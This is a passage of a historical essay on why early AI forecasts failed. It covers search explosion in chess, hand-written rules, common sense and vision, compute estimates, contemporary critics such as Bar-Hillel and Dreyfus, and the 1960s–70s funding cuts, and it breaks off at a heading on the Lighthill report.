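A chess program of the period chose its move by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own replies to those, then scoring the positions it reached. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves. Looking two half-moves ahead (one turn for each player) means examining 35 × 35, or 1,225 positions, and looking eight half-moves ahead means examining 35⁸, or about 2.25 trillion. At a thousand positions a second, a computer would need about 71 years to look eight half-moves ahead.

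Each extra half-move multiplies the work by 35, so a computer a thousand times as fast can search only about two half-moves further in the same time. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) put a search of every path through a whole game at about 10⁴⁰ moves for checkers and 10¹²⁰ for chess. He wrote that the chess calculation would take impossibly long even if every particle in the galaxy were part of one parallel computer running at the frequency of cosmic rays.

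Alpha-beta pruning, which McCarthy thought of at Dartmouth, saves much of this work. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead, even against the best reply. It then considers move B and finds a reply that wins the program's queen. It can skip the other replies to B, because B is already worse than A. If the program always looks at the best moves first, it can see eight half-moves ahead by examining only about 2 × 35⁴ positions, or three million, instead of 2.25 trillion. This would take 50 minutes instead of 71 years.

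Alpha-beta pruning saves the most work when a program examines the best moves first, but a program that already knew the best moves would not need to search. The real saving is therefore smaller, and with the worst possible ordering there is none. Even in the best case, the work grows exponentially, by a factor of about six for each half-move instead of 35. Around 1960, a group of MIT students added alpha-beta pruning to a chess program at McCarthy's suggestion. The program took five to twenty minutes per move on an IBM 7090, one of the fastest computers of the day, and played like an amateur with about a hundred games' experience.

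McCarthy's *Human-Level AI is harder than it seemed in 1955* notes that people prune in this way when they play chess, yet Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers had not noticed it. McCarthy concluded that people are not very good at identifying the rules of thumb they use themselves, which is a problem for a method that depends on writing those rules down. He also thought the ideas that work for chess were inadequate for Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, and with perfect ordering the 50-minute search would take three months.

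Minsky hoped that planning would shorten the search. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, with ten options at each, so that a blind search has 10²⁰ sequences to try. If the program first finds four intermediate goals, it has five short searches of four steps each, or 50,000 trials in all. It could try a million bad sets of goals first and still need billions of times fewer trials than the blind search. But outside tidy domains, nobody knew how to make a program find good intermediate goals. Minsky warned that any simple, single-principle scheme for an intelligent machine would "fail, rather sharply, for some modest level of problem difficulty".

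The Dartmouth proposal asked for a theory of how much work a calculation takes. Computer scientists had an important part of one by 1972, too late to temper the early forecasts. It concerns NP, the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. Here "quickly" means that the time grows like a fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square, rather than exponentially. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that one problem in logic, satisfiability, is as hard as any in NP. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a formula can be made true by choosing which of its variables are true and which are false. A quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that the same holds for a list of familiar problems about routes, packing and scheduling. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete.

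Before these results, a researcher whose program became too slow to finish could blame its particular rules of thumb. Afterwards, it seemed likely that no rules would work quickly in every case. This applied to propositional logic, the Logic Theorist's subject, because a formula is a theorem exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. But nobody has proved that quick methods don't exist, and the theory is about exact answers in the worst case. A program can often solve the cases that come up in practice, or find an answer that is good enough, as people do when they plan a route.

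### Small worlds

Researchers could limit the explosion by choosing a small domain. Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver compared its current expression with the goal, then looked in a table for a method that reduced the difference. In an example that Minsky works through, the program starts from "S and (not-P implies Q)" and has to reach "(Q or P) and S". S is on the wrong side of the "and", so the program swaps the two halves. The goal has "or" where this expression has "implies", so the program looks up a rule that turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q". Finally it swaps P and Q.

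Its inventors called this procedure general because its steps are not limited to logic. The table it used, however, applied only to logic, and Minsky noted that the method's success would depend on how specific the table's entries could be. A table for logic needs few entries, but nobody knew how to write one for running a shop.

The most impressive program of this kind was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It controlled a simulated robot arm above a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A person could type in ordinary English, telling it to pick up a big red block or asking why it had moved something. SHRDLU would obey, answer, or ask which block the person meant.

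SHRDLU interpreted sentences by combining grammar with the state of the table. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that the pyramid is already on a block and should go in the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. SHRDLU could choose between these readings by checking whether there was a blue pyramid on a block. The check worked because the program had a complete and correct list of everything in its world.

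Winograd gave an example of how much more a reader needs to know outside SHRDLU's world of blocks. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to use knowledge about councils and demonstrations. To extend SHRDLU to local politics, someone would have had to write down that knowledge and everything it depends on, then make the new rules work with the old ones. Nobody managed to do this, and Winograd later turned to designing software for people to use. In 1977 he compared AI with medieval alchemy, in which people mixed substances to see what would happen, though he credited the alchemists with gathering the data from which chemistry grew.

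### Everyday knowledge and perception

McCarthy had been arguing since the late 1950s that programs needed common sense. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes described one reason it is hard to supply, which they called the frame problem. Suppose a robot moves a chair, and the program has a rule that moving a chair changes its location. If the program reasons strictly by logic, it cannot conclude that the chair is still brown or that the door is still open without other rules to that effect. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts that an action might leave unchanged, a programmer who writes a rule for each combination needs up to 100,000 rules just for what stays the same. Logicians later found more compact ways to express this, but the program still needed information about the exceptions, such as the fact that a cat asleep on the chair moves with it.

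Douglas Lenat made the most determined attempt to write down everyday knowledge. In 1984 he started the Cyc project, and over the following decades his team entered millions of facts and rules by hand. Lenat hoped that Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. It had some commercial uses but never reached that point.

Vision and movement proved just as difficult, which surprised researchers more. By 1961 James Slagle's program at MIT could solve most of the integration problems it was given from the university's first-year calculus exams. Nearly a decade later, the robot Shakey still had trouble navigating corridors. In his 1988 book Moravec remarked that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests like an adult, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. People now call this Moravec's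 paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People find seeing easy because the brain does the work outside awareness, and for the same reason they can't write down the rules they use to recognise a cup, the way a logician can write down the rules of logic.

Seeing also takes a lot of computation. Moravec (1998) estimated how much in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* by comparing robot vision programs with the retina. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, some ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The computers that AI researchers used in the 1970s ran at about 1 MIPS. Finding the edges in an image,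 which is only the first step in recognising anything, would have taken them 100 seconds, compared with a tenth of a second for the retina.

The paradox describes what was hard for the methods of the time, and it has weakened since. Neural networks that learn from examples now recognise faces and speech well, but physical work in untidy surroundings remains difficult.

### Chess as a stand-in for intelligence

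Reasoning seemed to the field's pioneers to be the hard part of intelligence, so chess seemed like a good test. The Computer History Museum connects the importance of games in early AI with the pioneers' view of human intelligence, which drew on a tradition of Western philosophy going back to Aristotle. Chess was also practical because it has exact rules and anyone can tell who won.

McCarthy liked to quote the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who in 1965 called chess the *Drosophila* of AI. *Drosophila* is the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study inheritance. They learned a great deal about other animals from flies because inheritance works in much the same way in both. The early researchers similarly expected the principles behind great chess to carry over to other thinking.

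This would have held only if a machine needed those principles to play well, and it did not. Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes McCarthy as saying that the programs reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He complained elsewhere that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time from 1910 onward breeding fruit flies for racing.

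Even among people, chess skill is only loosely linked to general intelligence. Feigenbaum and McCorduck, whose history Muehlhauser quotes, pointed out that some brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess. But a person who plays well also has ordinary human abilities, such as talking and shopping. That connection exists only in people, so a machine's skill at chess doesn't show that it has those abilities too.

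### Too little computing, or too few ideas?

The Dartmouth proposal held that machine capacity was not "the major obstacle". Minsky took an extreme version of this view. In 1961 he would not quite rule out that an IBM 704 with more memory could match a person. The 704 could carry out at most about 40,000 instructions a second, and its largest memory held about 1.2 million bits.

Moravec came to believe that computers of that kind were hopelessly inadequate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls working on computer vision at Stanford in the early 1970s under McCarthy, who held that existing machines were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs (in one joking version, two Newtons and three Einsteins). Moravec tried to work out how much computing a brain does, and his answer kept rising:

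- In 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations a second.
- In the mid-1980s he started from the retina instead, scaled up by the number of neurons in the brain, and got 10¹³.
- In the 1990s he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gave 10¹⁴, or 100 million MIPS.

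The IBM 704 was about 2.5 billion times too slow by the last of these estimates. Even if Moravec's figure is a thousand times too high, the machine was still more than two million times too slow.

Moravec also had some historical evidence. He said that AI researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS for decades. (He counts from the 1950s, although the 704 was far slower than that.) Computing became much cheaper in those years, but researchers' workstations were only as powerful as earlier million-dollar machines. Speeds rose from about 1990, reaching 100 MIPS by the middle of the decade, and robots began to do things such as driving long distances fast. The timing fits his view that AI improves as fast as researchers' hardware does. However, researchers were also improving their programs in those years, so the timing alone can't show how much each contributed.

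The brain estimates have a more basic weakness, which Moravec acknowledged. In a 1998 book chapter, he calculated that 100 million MIPS spread over 100 billion neurons leaves 1,000 instructions a second for each. That is probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His figure assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what large groups of neurons achieve together, and nobody had such programs. It is therefore the computing power a machine would need once someone had solved the programming problem, which McCarthy said was holding the field back. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain's neurons and their pulses would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

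McCarthy kept to his opinion in *What is artificial intelligence?*, a Q&A for the public, where he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) gives this some support. Using Moravec's figure, Grace calculated that enough computing to run a brain already cost about $3 an hour. If his figure and her prices were right, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". There was no robot revolution in 2015, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong. However, her calculation covers the cost of running a finished program, not the cost of finding one, and training a system that learns takes far more computing than using it for an hour.

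Both sides could cite even Deep Blue as evidence. Moravec rated it as equivalent to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his estimate for the human brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and took the result as support for that estimate. The support is weak, because he could have matched a machine of almost any speed by choosing a different efficiency. McCarthy wrote that computers needed many millions of times as much computing as a human to play chess at this level, and blamed the field's limited understanding of intelligence. He was presumably counting the positions each player considers, about 200 million a second for Deep Blue and perhaps a few for Kasparov, whereas Moravec was counting everything the brain does.

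One way to weigh the two readings is to imagine that researchers in 1970 had computers a million times as fast. Their chess programs would have become very strong, much as Deep Blue did. SHRDLU would have given the same answers sooner. Vision researchers could have tested ideas in minutes instead of weeks, and neural network researchers would probably have gained the most.

Few people in the 1960s thought that neural networks were worth such a machine. Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) said that writing heuristic programs was the more productive approach "so far". Minsky expected that networks with little built-in structure would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed programs at solving problems. He was also sceptical of hill-climbing, in which a system makes small adjustments and keeps those that help. He argued that on hard problems most small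 changes make no difference and a few make a large one, so the system mostly wanders without improving. Neural networks later turned out to learn very well by small adjustments, but showing this took better training methods, a lot of data and much faster computers. The field therefore lacked both ideas and computing power, and the lack of computing power meant the ideas took longer to find. McCarthy was right that faster computers would not have rescued the symbolic programs of his day, but the computers he thought sufficient were not powerful enough to show how well neural networks could work.

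### Mitchell's fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, whose lecture slides set old forecasts beside a newer one, has also tried to identify what such forecasts have in common. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk in which she listed five fallacies in thinking about AI. She grouped them into four in a paper published the same year.

1. Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so progress on one task is progress towards all of them. Hopes for chess and for SHRDLU depended on this. (It is close to what critics call the first-step fallacy.)
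2. What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines. Moravec's paradox is the counterexample.
3. A program does what its name suggests. If people say that a program "reads" texts, they start to expect from it what they expect of a human reader. Mitchell takes this point from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who in 1976 complained about the excitement that the name "General Problem Solver" had caused and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.
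4. Intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell thinks that the body and the emotions may be inseparable from human intelligence, in which case estimates like Moravec's leave out part of what a machine needs.

The first three points fit the early period well, but the fourth is more doubtful. Language models have learned a good deal of everyday knowledge from text, without a body or physical experience, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of her claim. She also says little about dates. A commenter in *Why AI is harder than we think*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of her paper, reasonably complained that they couldn't tell whether she expected human-level AI sooner or later than the people who publish numerical forecasts. Her four points are a reason to distrust a confident forecast, but they can't be used to work out how many years to add to it.

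Mitchell's fallacies are errors of reasoning that people can make about any kind of machine, but several of the technical obstacles were narrower and came from writing programs by hand. Programmers could only enter rules that somebody knew, so they could not directly supply abilities that people have but cannot explain, such as recognising a cup or seeing whom "they" refers to. They also had to repeat the work for each new subject. The frame problem, in McCarthy and Hayes's form, arises only for a program that reasons from explicit statements. A system that learns from examples avoids much of this difficulty, but it needs a great many examples and a great deal of computing, so slow machines hindered neural networks even more than they hindered symbolic programs.

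Combinatorial explosion affects any AI system that has to search through long plans or proofs, not only symbolic ones. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it used neural networks to narrow down which moves to examine, but it still had to search among them.

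## Did anyone at the time see the problems?

Between 1959 and 1965, several people described obstacles that went on to hold the field back for decades. Among them was Claude Shannon, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop. Their objections came in time to help people judge the early forecasts, unlike the theory of NP-complete problems, which came too late.

### Shannon and Pierce

Shannon was open to the idea of thinking machines. At a panel discussion in 1961, he described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged computer scientists by how far they believed machines could think. It ran from people who saw computers as glorified slide rules, on the far right, to people who thought computers were already close to thinking, on the far left. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center".

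In the remarks Muehlhauser reproduces, Shannon accepted that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly. But the imitation might be very slow, and someone would first have to describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do. The computers of the day were good at long calculations and bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. They also worked differently from brains. One wrong connection usually made a computer malfunction, whereas a brain keeps working with many faulty parts. A computer did one small operation after another, while much of the nervous system is active at once.

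Shannon suspected that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might require a new type of computer. Its components would work together in groups, and no single component would have a job that was easy to describe. He warned that such a machine might be very hard to invent. His description fits a modern neural network quite well, but these networks run on digital chips, so the change he expected in the computer came mostly in the program.

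In 1963 Shannon expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing very spectacular from neural networks in that time. He estimated that the brain had some ten billion neurons, while simulated networks had a few thousand at best, and nobody knew how to connect ten billion parts to make a brain. He thought first-rate translation would require some notion of what the text meant. He also thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came at all. He gave no exact dates, so his predictions can't be checked the way Simon's can, but they were a better guide to the next twenty years than Simon's were.

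John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, spoke at the same event and was a little more sceptical than Shannon. He admitted he was not an expert on computers. McCarthy told him his picture was static and relied on partly obsolete practices. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy's points in turn. Minsky then offered his bets on what an IBM 704 could do with the right program. Pierce called them "nice bets" and asked how long they would have to wait.

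Nobody needed a theory of the mind to ask that question. Minsky could never lose a bet that had no deadline, so his offer gave the audience little information about the next ten years. But the missing deadline didn't show that he was wrong. Pierce, who died in 2002, lived to see computers other than the 704 read print faster than people.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a machine translation researcher, made the most precise early argument. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) asked how a computer could translate a short passage about a boy, Little John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The difficult sentence is "The box was in the pen."

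A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Many languages have different words for the two, so a translator must choose. English speakers choose the enclosure at once because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. They can't get those sizes from the grammar or the rest of the passage. In an influential 1949 memorandum, Warren Weaver suggested that a computer could determine a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel objected that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their own knowledge to the text.

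Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why one couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Anyone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. A machine might do the same, but nobody had seriously proposed a way for it to select which inferences to make.

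Bar-Hillel also explained why translation looked nearly solved. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has so many ambiguous words that it could be translated into English in tens of thousands of ways. If a program settles all but four words, and each has three possible meanings, only 3⁴, or 81, versions remain. The program seems to have done over 99 per cent of the work. But the remaining words are the hard ones, and Bar-Hillel expected the last 20 per cent of the job to take many times the effort of the first 80. He recommended that people stop waiting for perfect machines and build systems in which a human editor corrected the output.

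Oettinger (1963), who had built an early mechanical dictionary, broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's critique.

Bar-Hillel went too far when he claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could interpret the sentence correctly. He had shown that the methods of 1960 lacked something, which was a good reason to expect delay but did not rule out every other method. Today's language models can translate the passage correctly. He had considered a similar approach himself, listing machines that learn to translate among the problems worth studying (Bar-Hillel 1959). He was less keen on the statistical methods that eventually succeeded, and in a section of his main survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, he criticised people who overestimated them.

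The librarian Mortimer Taube also attacked machine translation, in a 1961 book, but with a much weaker argument. He thought machine intelligence was ruled out by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Muehlhauser, who gave up on the book after four chapters, points out that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so Taube needed to explain why machines couldn't be. Taube also argued that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have any, again relying mainly on Gödel for the claim about computers. He seemed to argue that machines could not learn, while admitting that a checkers program already did. Bar-Hillel, by contrast, named a particular piece of knowledge that programs lacked, and anyone could check whether a new program had it.

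### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, came to AI through his brother Stuart, who worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired him to evaluate its work on AI under Newell and Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in most of them. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, but its successor had run into problems of organisation that Newell called largely unsolved. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Gelernter had written that year that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines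 were not doing so by then.

Two leading researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. People now use the name "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating success on a simple version of a problem as the first step on a continuous path to the full solution. A 1982 *Fortune* article applied the name to AI's past habits, and Dreyfus later used it too.

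Some first steps do lead to further progress. Neural networks could do very little in the 1950s, yet today's systems developed from them. To show that a success is a dead end, a critic has to find something that the success depends on and that harder problems don't provide. Dreyfus tried to do this by describing three human abilities that he thought existing programs lacked.

- *Fringe consciousness* is awareness of things that a person is not attending to. A chess player whose remarks Simon had recorded said, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then began to work through moves. Something about the whole board had drawn his attention to that piece, and Dreyfus saw no evidence that he had checked the others one by one.
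- *Telling the essential from the accidental* lets people see what a problem is about before they start on it. Newell, Shaw and Simon's planning program ignored unimportant steps in logic, but the programmers had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones beforehand.
- *Ambiguity tolerance* lets people make a meaning only as exact as they need. "Stand near me" may mean inches when someone says it to a child in a crowd, and a mile when one scientist says it to another at a bomb test.

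The planning program example is the most convincing. If people do the sorting before the program runs, its success is little evidence that it could solve a problem nobody has sorted. Dreyfus used the three abilities to divide intelligent activity into four areas and to say what digital computers could do in each.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Nonsense syllables, word-by-word dictionaries | Programmable | Programs already did this |
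| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, checkers | Programmable | Checkers solved in 2007 |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Programmable only to a small extent | Computers beat champions in 1997 and 2016 |
| Informal activities | Riddles, translation in context, recognising distorted patterns | Beyond digital computers | Slow progress for decades, then large advances by systems that learn |

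Dreyfus was roughly right about which areas would be harder, but wrong about how far computers would get. Armstrong and colleagues, who used his paper as a case study, call its predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965. They credit him with foreseeing that the optimism would fade and with giving mostly the right reasons, such as the problems of context and ambiguous language. They think he pushed his conclusions to extremes. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", and that nobody could yet do anything directly towards building intelligent machines.

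### The reply from MIT

AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or, in Muehlhauser's judgement, misrepresented him. Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously, and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote the longest rebuttal. Papert (1968) complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus's facts were almost always wrong, and that Dreyfus took technical problems that Newell and Simon had reported and treated them as absolute obstacles for every possible program.

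Papert separated three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that computers have some limit, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was close. He thought the first was useless without specifying where the limit was, since people have limits too. He denied the second, writing that Dreyfus had relied on old papers and had mistaken the move to specialised technical problems for a lack of progress. Similarly, an engineer who works on supersonic airliners may be unable to build a whole aeroplane, but that does not mean aviation has stagnated.

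Papert's best reply was to the third claim. Dreyfus had judged all digital computers by the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, and never asked what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation recognised no number between "twenty" and "enormous". This was a real gap in Dreyfus's argument, given how much computing neural networks turned out to need.

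Papert could also point to a chess game that Dreyfus lost in 1967 to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus's defenders can reply that he wrote in 1965 that no program *yet* played even amateur chess, not that none ever would. That defence works for that sentence, but he made a stronger claim elsewhere in the paper. A program may have to determine whether a forced mate is possible before it can determine whether a piece is in danger, and it may have to determine which pieces are in danger before it can determine whether a forced mate is possible. Dreyfus argued that if programmers kept refining their definitions of such conditions, they would end up with a loop, and the limits of chess programs would become "a matter of principle".

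Deep Blue used an approximate score for each position and searched many moves ahead, so it did not need a perfect definition of danger. Dreyfus was right that people don't play like that, but wrong to think this difference would keep a computer from playing well.

### Do the objections apply to systems that learn?

Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by noting that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one that follows hand-written symbolic rules. Armstrong and colleagues read the term literally and think the 1965 paper claims a limit on digital machines. Each reading fits part of the paper. When Dreyfus compared people with existing programs, he conceded that he could not set a limit on how closely clever programming might approximate human results. Later in the paper, he argued that some information was inaccessible to any digital machine.

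The objections to hand-written rules barely apply to a system that learns from data. AlphaGo's networks learned which moves looked promising without anyone listing the cues. Similarly, no one has to write Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia. The passage about Little John does not give the size of a toy box, but millions of other texts contain clues to it, and a language model learns from them. Weaver's idea of using the surrounding words was more promising than Bar-Hillel allowed, provided the machine was also trained on a lot of other text.

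Dreyfus's arguments against any digital computer would apply to learning systems too, if they were sound. One was that each word's meaning depends on the other words around it, so a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle any. But computers can handle this sort of circle by starting with a guess and revising it. Suppose that *x* = *y*/2 + 1 and *y* = *x*/2 + 1. If both start at 0, repeatedly applying the equations gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and these values approach the solution, 2. The networks in language models do something loosely similar. They represent each word by a list of numbers and revise it through many layers using the other words, without first fixing what any of them means.

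Another argument was that an endless number of facts might matter in real life. A horse may lose because it is allergic to goldenrod, or because its jockey has quarrelled with the owner. A computer could never check every fact, and if it left some out it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. That is true, but people also overlook relevant facts. Papert called this kind of reasoning the "superhuman human fallacy", because it compares real machines with an idealised person.

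Dreyfus's point about goals has held up better. He argued that people often discover what they want only while trying to get it, and that a program needs someone to tell it what is essential. People still choose much of what learning systems are rewarded for in training. This makes it harder to get the systems to do what their users want, but it has not stopped them from becoming very capable.

He also denied that learning could get round the problem. A child who sees someone point at a table and say "brown" can't tell whether the word means the colour, the shape or the table, unless the child already shares some of the speaker's interests. In a 1988 essay contrasting logical and neural approaches to AI, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus raised a similar worry about neural networks. A network could generalise from its examples in endless ways, and they suspected that it would need something like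 a human brain, body and needs to generalise as people do. Language models have no body, but they learn from text that people wrote and often from people's ratings of their answers, so they may indirectly pick up some of the human sense of what is relevant.

Researchers were still having this argument in 2023. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, published that year by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, is a history of a test made of sentences like Winograd's one about the councilmen and the demonstrators. By 2019, language models with extra training on such sentences were scoring above 90 per cent. The paper takes this as a lesson that a system can pass a stand-in task without having all the common sense the task was meant to measure. The same year, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cited a survey in which 480 language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only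 on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They suggested that such models may have a kind of understanding unlike a person's. This is a different dispute from Bar-Hillel's, since he had claimed that a computer could not even pick the right word.

### Could a careful investigator have known?

Dreyfus's success might have been luck. When Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh posted their case study on a forum as *AI prediction case study 2*, a commenter called him a "stopped clock". If most bold forecasts fail, someone who rejects all of them will usually be right without any insight. Someone replied that Dreyfus had also given detailed reasons, which were at least a weak sign of a good prediction. The paper's four areas support this reply, because someone who rejected every forecast would not have separated checkers from translation.

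But few people in 1965 had much reason to trust him. Armstrong and colleagues note that he was an outsider who contradicted the experts, and that outsiders' predictions are usually wrong. They think the computer scientists should at least have accepted that he might be right and watched to see whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued.

Muehlhauser considered what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have shared the hopes of optimists like Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to people like them. If he had spent more than 40 hours on it and his job had been to estimate progress for a major funder, he thinks he would probably have come closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

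He admits that he can't test this, because he can't read Dreyfus without knowing how the next fifty years went. He might never have opened a philosopher's critique of computer science. If he had, he might not have followed the arguments, or might have assumed that they contained a technical mistake because the experts were unimpressed. He is more confident that he would have listened to Shannon, whose reputation was probably higher than Simon's or Minsky's at the time. But it is easier to pick Shannon out from other eminent people who disagreed when one already knows who was right.

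## Did broken promises end the funding, and could that happen again?

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. In the usual account, researchers promised too much, their funders lost patience, and the money stopped. Most histories put one winter in the late 1980s, and it is well documented. Techopedia gives the usual dates for the first winter, 1974 to 1980, but that one may not have happened, at least not to the field as a whole.

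After the Rockefeller Foundation's small grant for the Dartmouth workshop, American AI depended mainly on military money. From the early 1960s its main funder was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, gave large sums to groups he knew, without competitive review or fixed deliverables. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world, and most of it went to MIT and Stanford. The $2.2 million grant to MIT in 1963 that Techopedia mentions paid for Project MAC, a larger computing project that Minsky's group joined, so only part of it went to AI.

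In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian of computing Thomas Haigh explains why this arrangement was risky. A few laboratories did most of the work, needed expensive computers, and had nothing to sell that might attract other sponsors, so they had to keep persuading the same few officials that a spectacular success was close.

### Machine translation, 1966

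Machine translation lost its funding first. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had paid for translation research for about a decade (Hutchins 1996), spending about $20 million in total. In April 1964, at the request of the National Science Foundation's director, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

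ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) treated translation as a service that agencies buy. It found that there were enough human translators to meet demand, and that correcting machine output saved little or nothing over translating by hand. There had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and the committee wrote that "none is in immediate prospect".

But the committee wanted the government to keep supporting research on language. It argued that linguists needed computers to cope with the quantity and complexity of their data. Pierce wrote a separate statement because reviewers feared that officials would read the report as a reason to stop paying for computational linguistics. He suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on that research, compared with the roughly $2 million a year that the agencies had been spending on translation.

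The reviewers were right to worry. By 1967, according to Nelson (1967), a news report in *Science*, only a small number of American institutions still had translation projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. Hutchins notes that most funded research on language processing had gone into full-scale translation, so the cut affected nearly all of that field. The familiar story mostly fits here, because researchers had promised a useful product, the product was poor, and its sponsors stopped paying. However, ARPA kept funding the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford for years afterwards.

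### Congress and DARPA

The Mansfield Amendment had little to do with AI's results. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, wanted to reduce the military's influence on universities during the Vietnam War. His amendment barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a clear connection to a specific military function, and it applied to physics and mathematics as much as to AI. Congress passed it in late 1969, not in 1973 as Haigh writes, and loosened its wording a year later. It therefore came before Lighthill's critical 1973 report on British AI, which people sometimes blame for the American cuts too.

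The amendment did not set an amount for AI funding, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the changes DARPA's managers made next. They asked for more direct military justification and attached more conditions to their grants. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, wanted each project's leaders to explain what they were trying to do, what it would cost, and how anyone could check whether it had worked. These questions were reasonable, but Licklider had not asked them, so a laboratory that had planned its work under his rules could lose funding under Heilmeier's without changing what it did.

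Two of the agency's decisions show that a funding cut could be only loosely connected with failure. ARPA stopped funding the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) project that had produced the robot Shakey. Shakey had fallen well short of the claims in *Life*, though those claims were Brad Darrach's. The agency also spent about $15 million over five years on programs to understand speech. The target was a vocabulary of 1,000 words with few errors, and in 1976 a Carnegie Mellon program called Harpy met it. DARPA declined to fund the next stage even though Harpy's designers had delivered what they promised. Its managers had grounds for doubting that Harpy was useful, because the program had succeeded partly by using a strict grammar that limited what a speaker could say next.

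### The Lighthill report

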